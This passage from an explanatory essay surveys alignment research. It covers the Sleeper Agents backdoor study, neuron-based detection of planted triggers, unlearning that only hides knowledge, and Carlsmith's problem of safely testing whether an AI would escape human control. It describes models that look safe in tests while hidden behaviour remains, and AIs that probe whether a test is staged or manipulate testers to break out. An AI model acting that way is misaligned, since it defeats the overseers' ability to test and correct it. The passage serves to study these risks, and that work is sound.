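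Some evidence supports the more hopeful view. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on larger models. But each problem was already understood well enough to have public benchmarks, and the new tests looked for the same problem that the training had targeted. Lindsey is concerned about contexts that nobody had in mind when they designed the training.

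An older experiment shows that safety training can miss a state completely. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared in the input. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the bad behavior survived later training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training on inputs chosen to provoke misbehavior. In some cases, this last method taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests while the hidden behavior remained.

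If the trigger never appears in safety training, any improvement in the triggered state has to spread from other states. The models had already learned to behave differently when they saw the trigger, so little of the improvement spread. The result shows that safety training can fail to remove a hidden policy. Because the researchers created that policy deliberately, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

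A later paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models, including models with planted triggers, with the same neurons before fine-tuning. The comparison helped auditors find the planted behavior from the models' weights without waiting for a trigger to appear, but it requires an earlier version of the model. The paper also found that most of the methods it tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide that knowledge instead of removing it.

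In *Teaching Claude Why*, the benefits of training on the constitution also survived later reinforcement learning. This was an easier test than the one in *Sleeper Agents* because the later training rewarded harmless behavior too. A harder test would be to train the model with rewards for conduct that conflicts with the constitution, then see what it does in situations that this training didn't cover.

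Hubinger has since written in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but that future ones remain a serious worry.

### Options too dangerous to test

One reason to worry about future models is that the situations that matter most may be impossible to test. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could escape human control. Testing directly whether an AI would decline to escape requires giving it a real chance to do so. If it took control, nobody could correct the mistake and try again. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes."

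Incentives are weakest in these situations. A penalty deters an agent only if someone can still impose it afterwards, and people might be unable to penalize an AI that had escaped their control. Its behavior would then depend mostly on its own preferences and any habits it learned in training.

A staged test avoids the danger by ensuring that misbehavior can't succeed. If a model passes 3,000 such tests without misbehaving, we can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one in a thousand tests of that kind. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the situation we care about. A model disposed to take control would look for signs of whether an attempt could succeed, and every safe test must differ from the real situation in that one respect.

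Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. You can be confident that a good friend wouldn't kill you even if the friend has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the moon without being able to rehearse the whole mission safely. An AI also has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one. But Carlsmith lists several reasons an AI is harder to judge than a friend. People may be unable to evaluate its work or get it to behave well even in safe situations, they may lack access to the situations they want to study, the AI may be trying to mislead them, and they understand little of how it works inside.

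Carlsmith proposes getting an AI to follow instructions in safe situations, checking that it isn't faking, and then studying how its behavior carries over from one kind of safe situation to another. Once researchers could predict and control this well, they would have grounds for trusting the AI in dangerous situations, where its instructions would rule out taking control. Kutasov and colleagues did a small study of this kind when they moved from advice to honeypots. How much we can learn from it about real danger depends on whether the step from a staged temptation to a real one is similar to the one from advice to honeypots.

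That step would also have to be repeated. Carlsmith points out that each new set of dangerous situations is another first attempt, although earlier successes would provide some evidence. Fewer tests are safe as AIs become more capable. A test that involves talking to a person stops being safe once the AI can manipulate that person into helping it, and a test on a computer network stops being safe once the AI can break out of the network.
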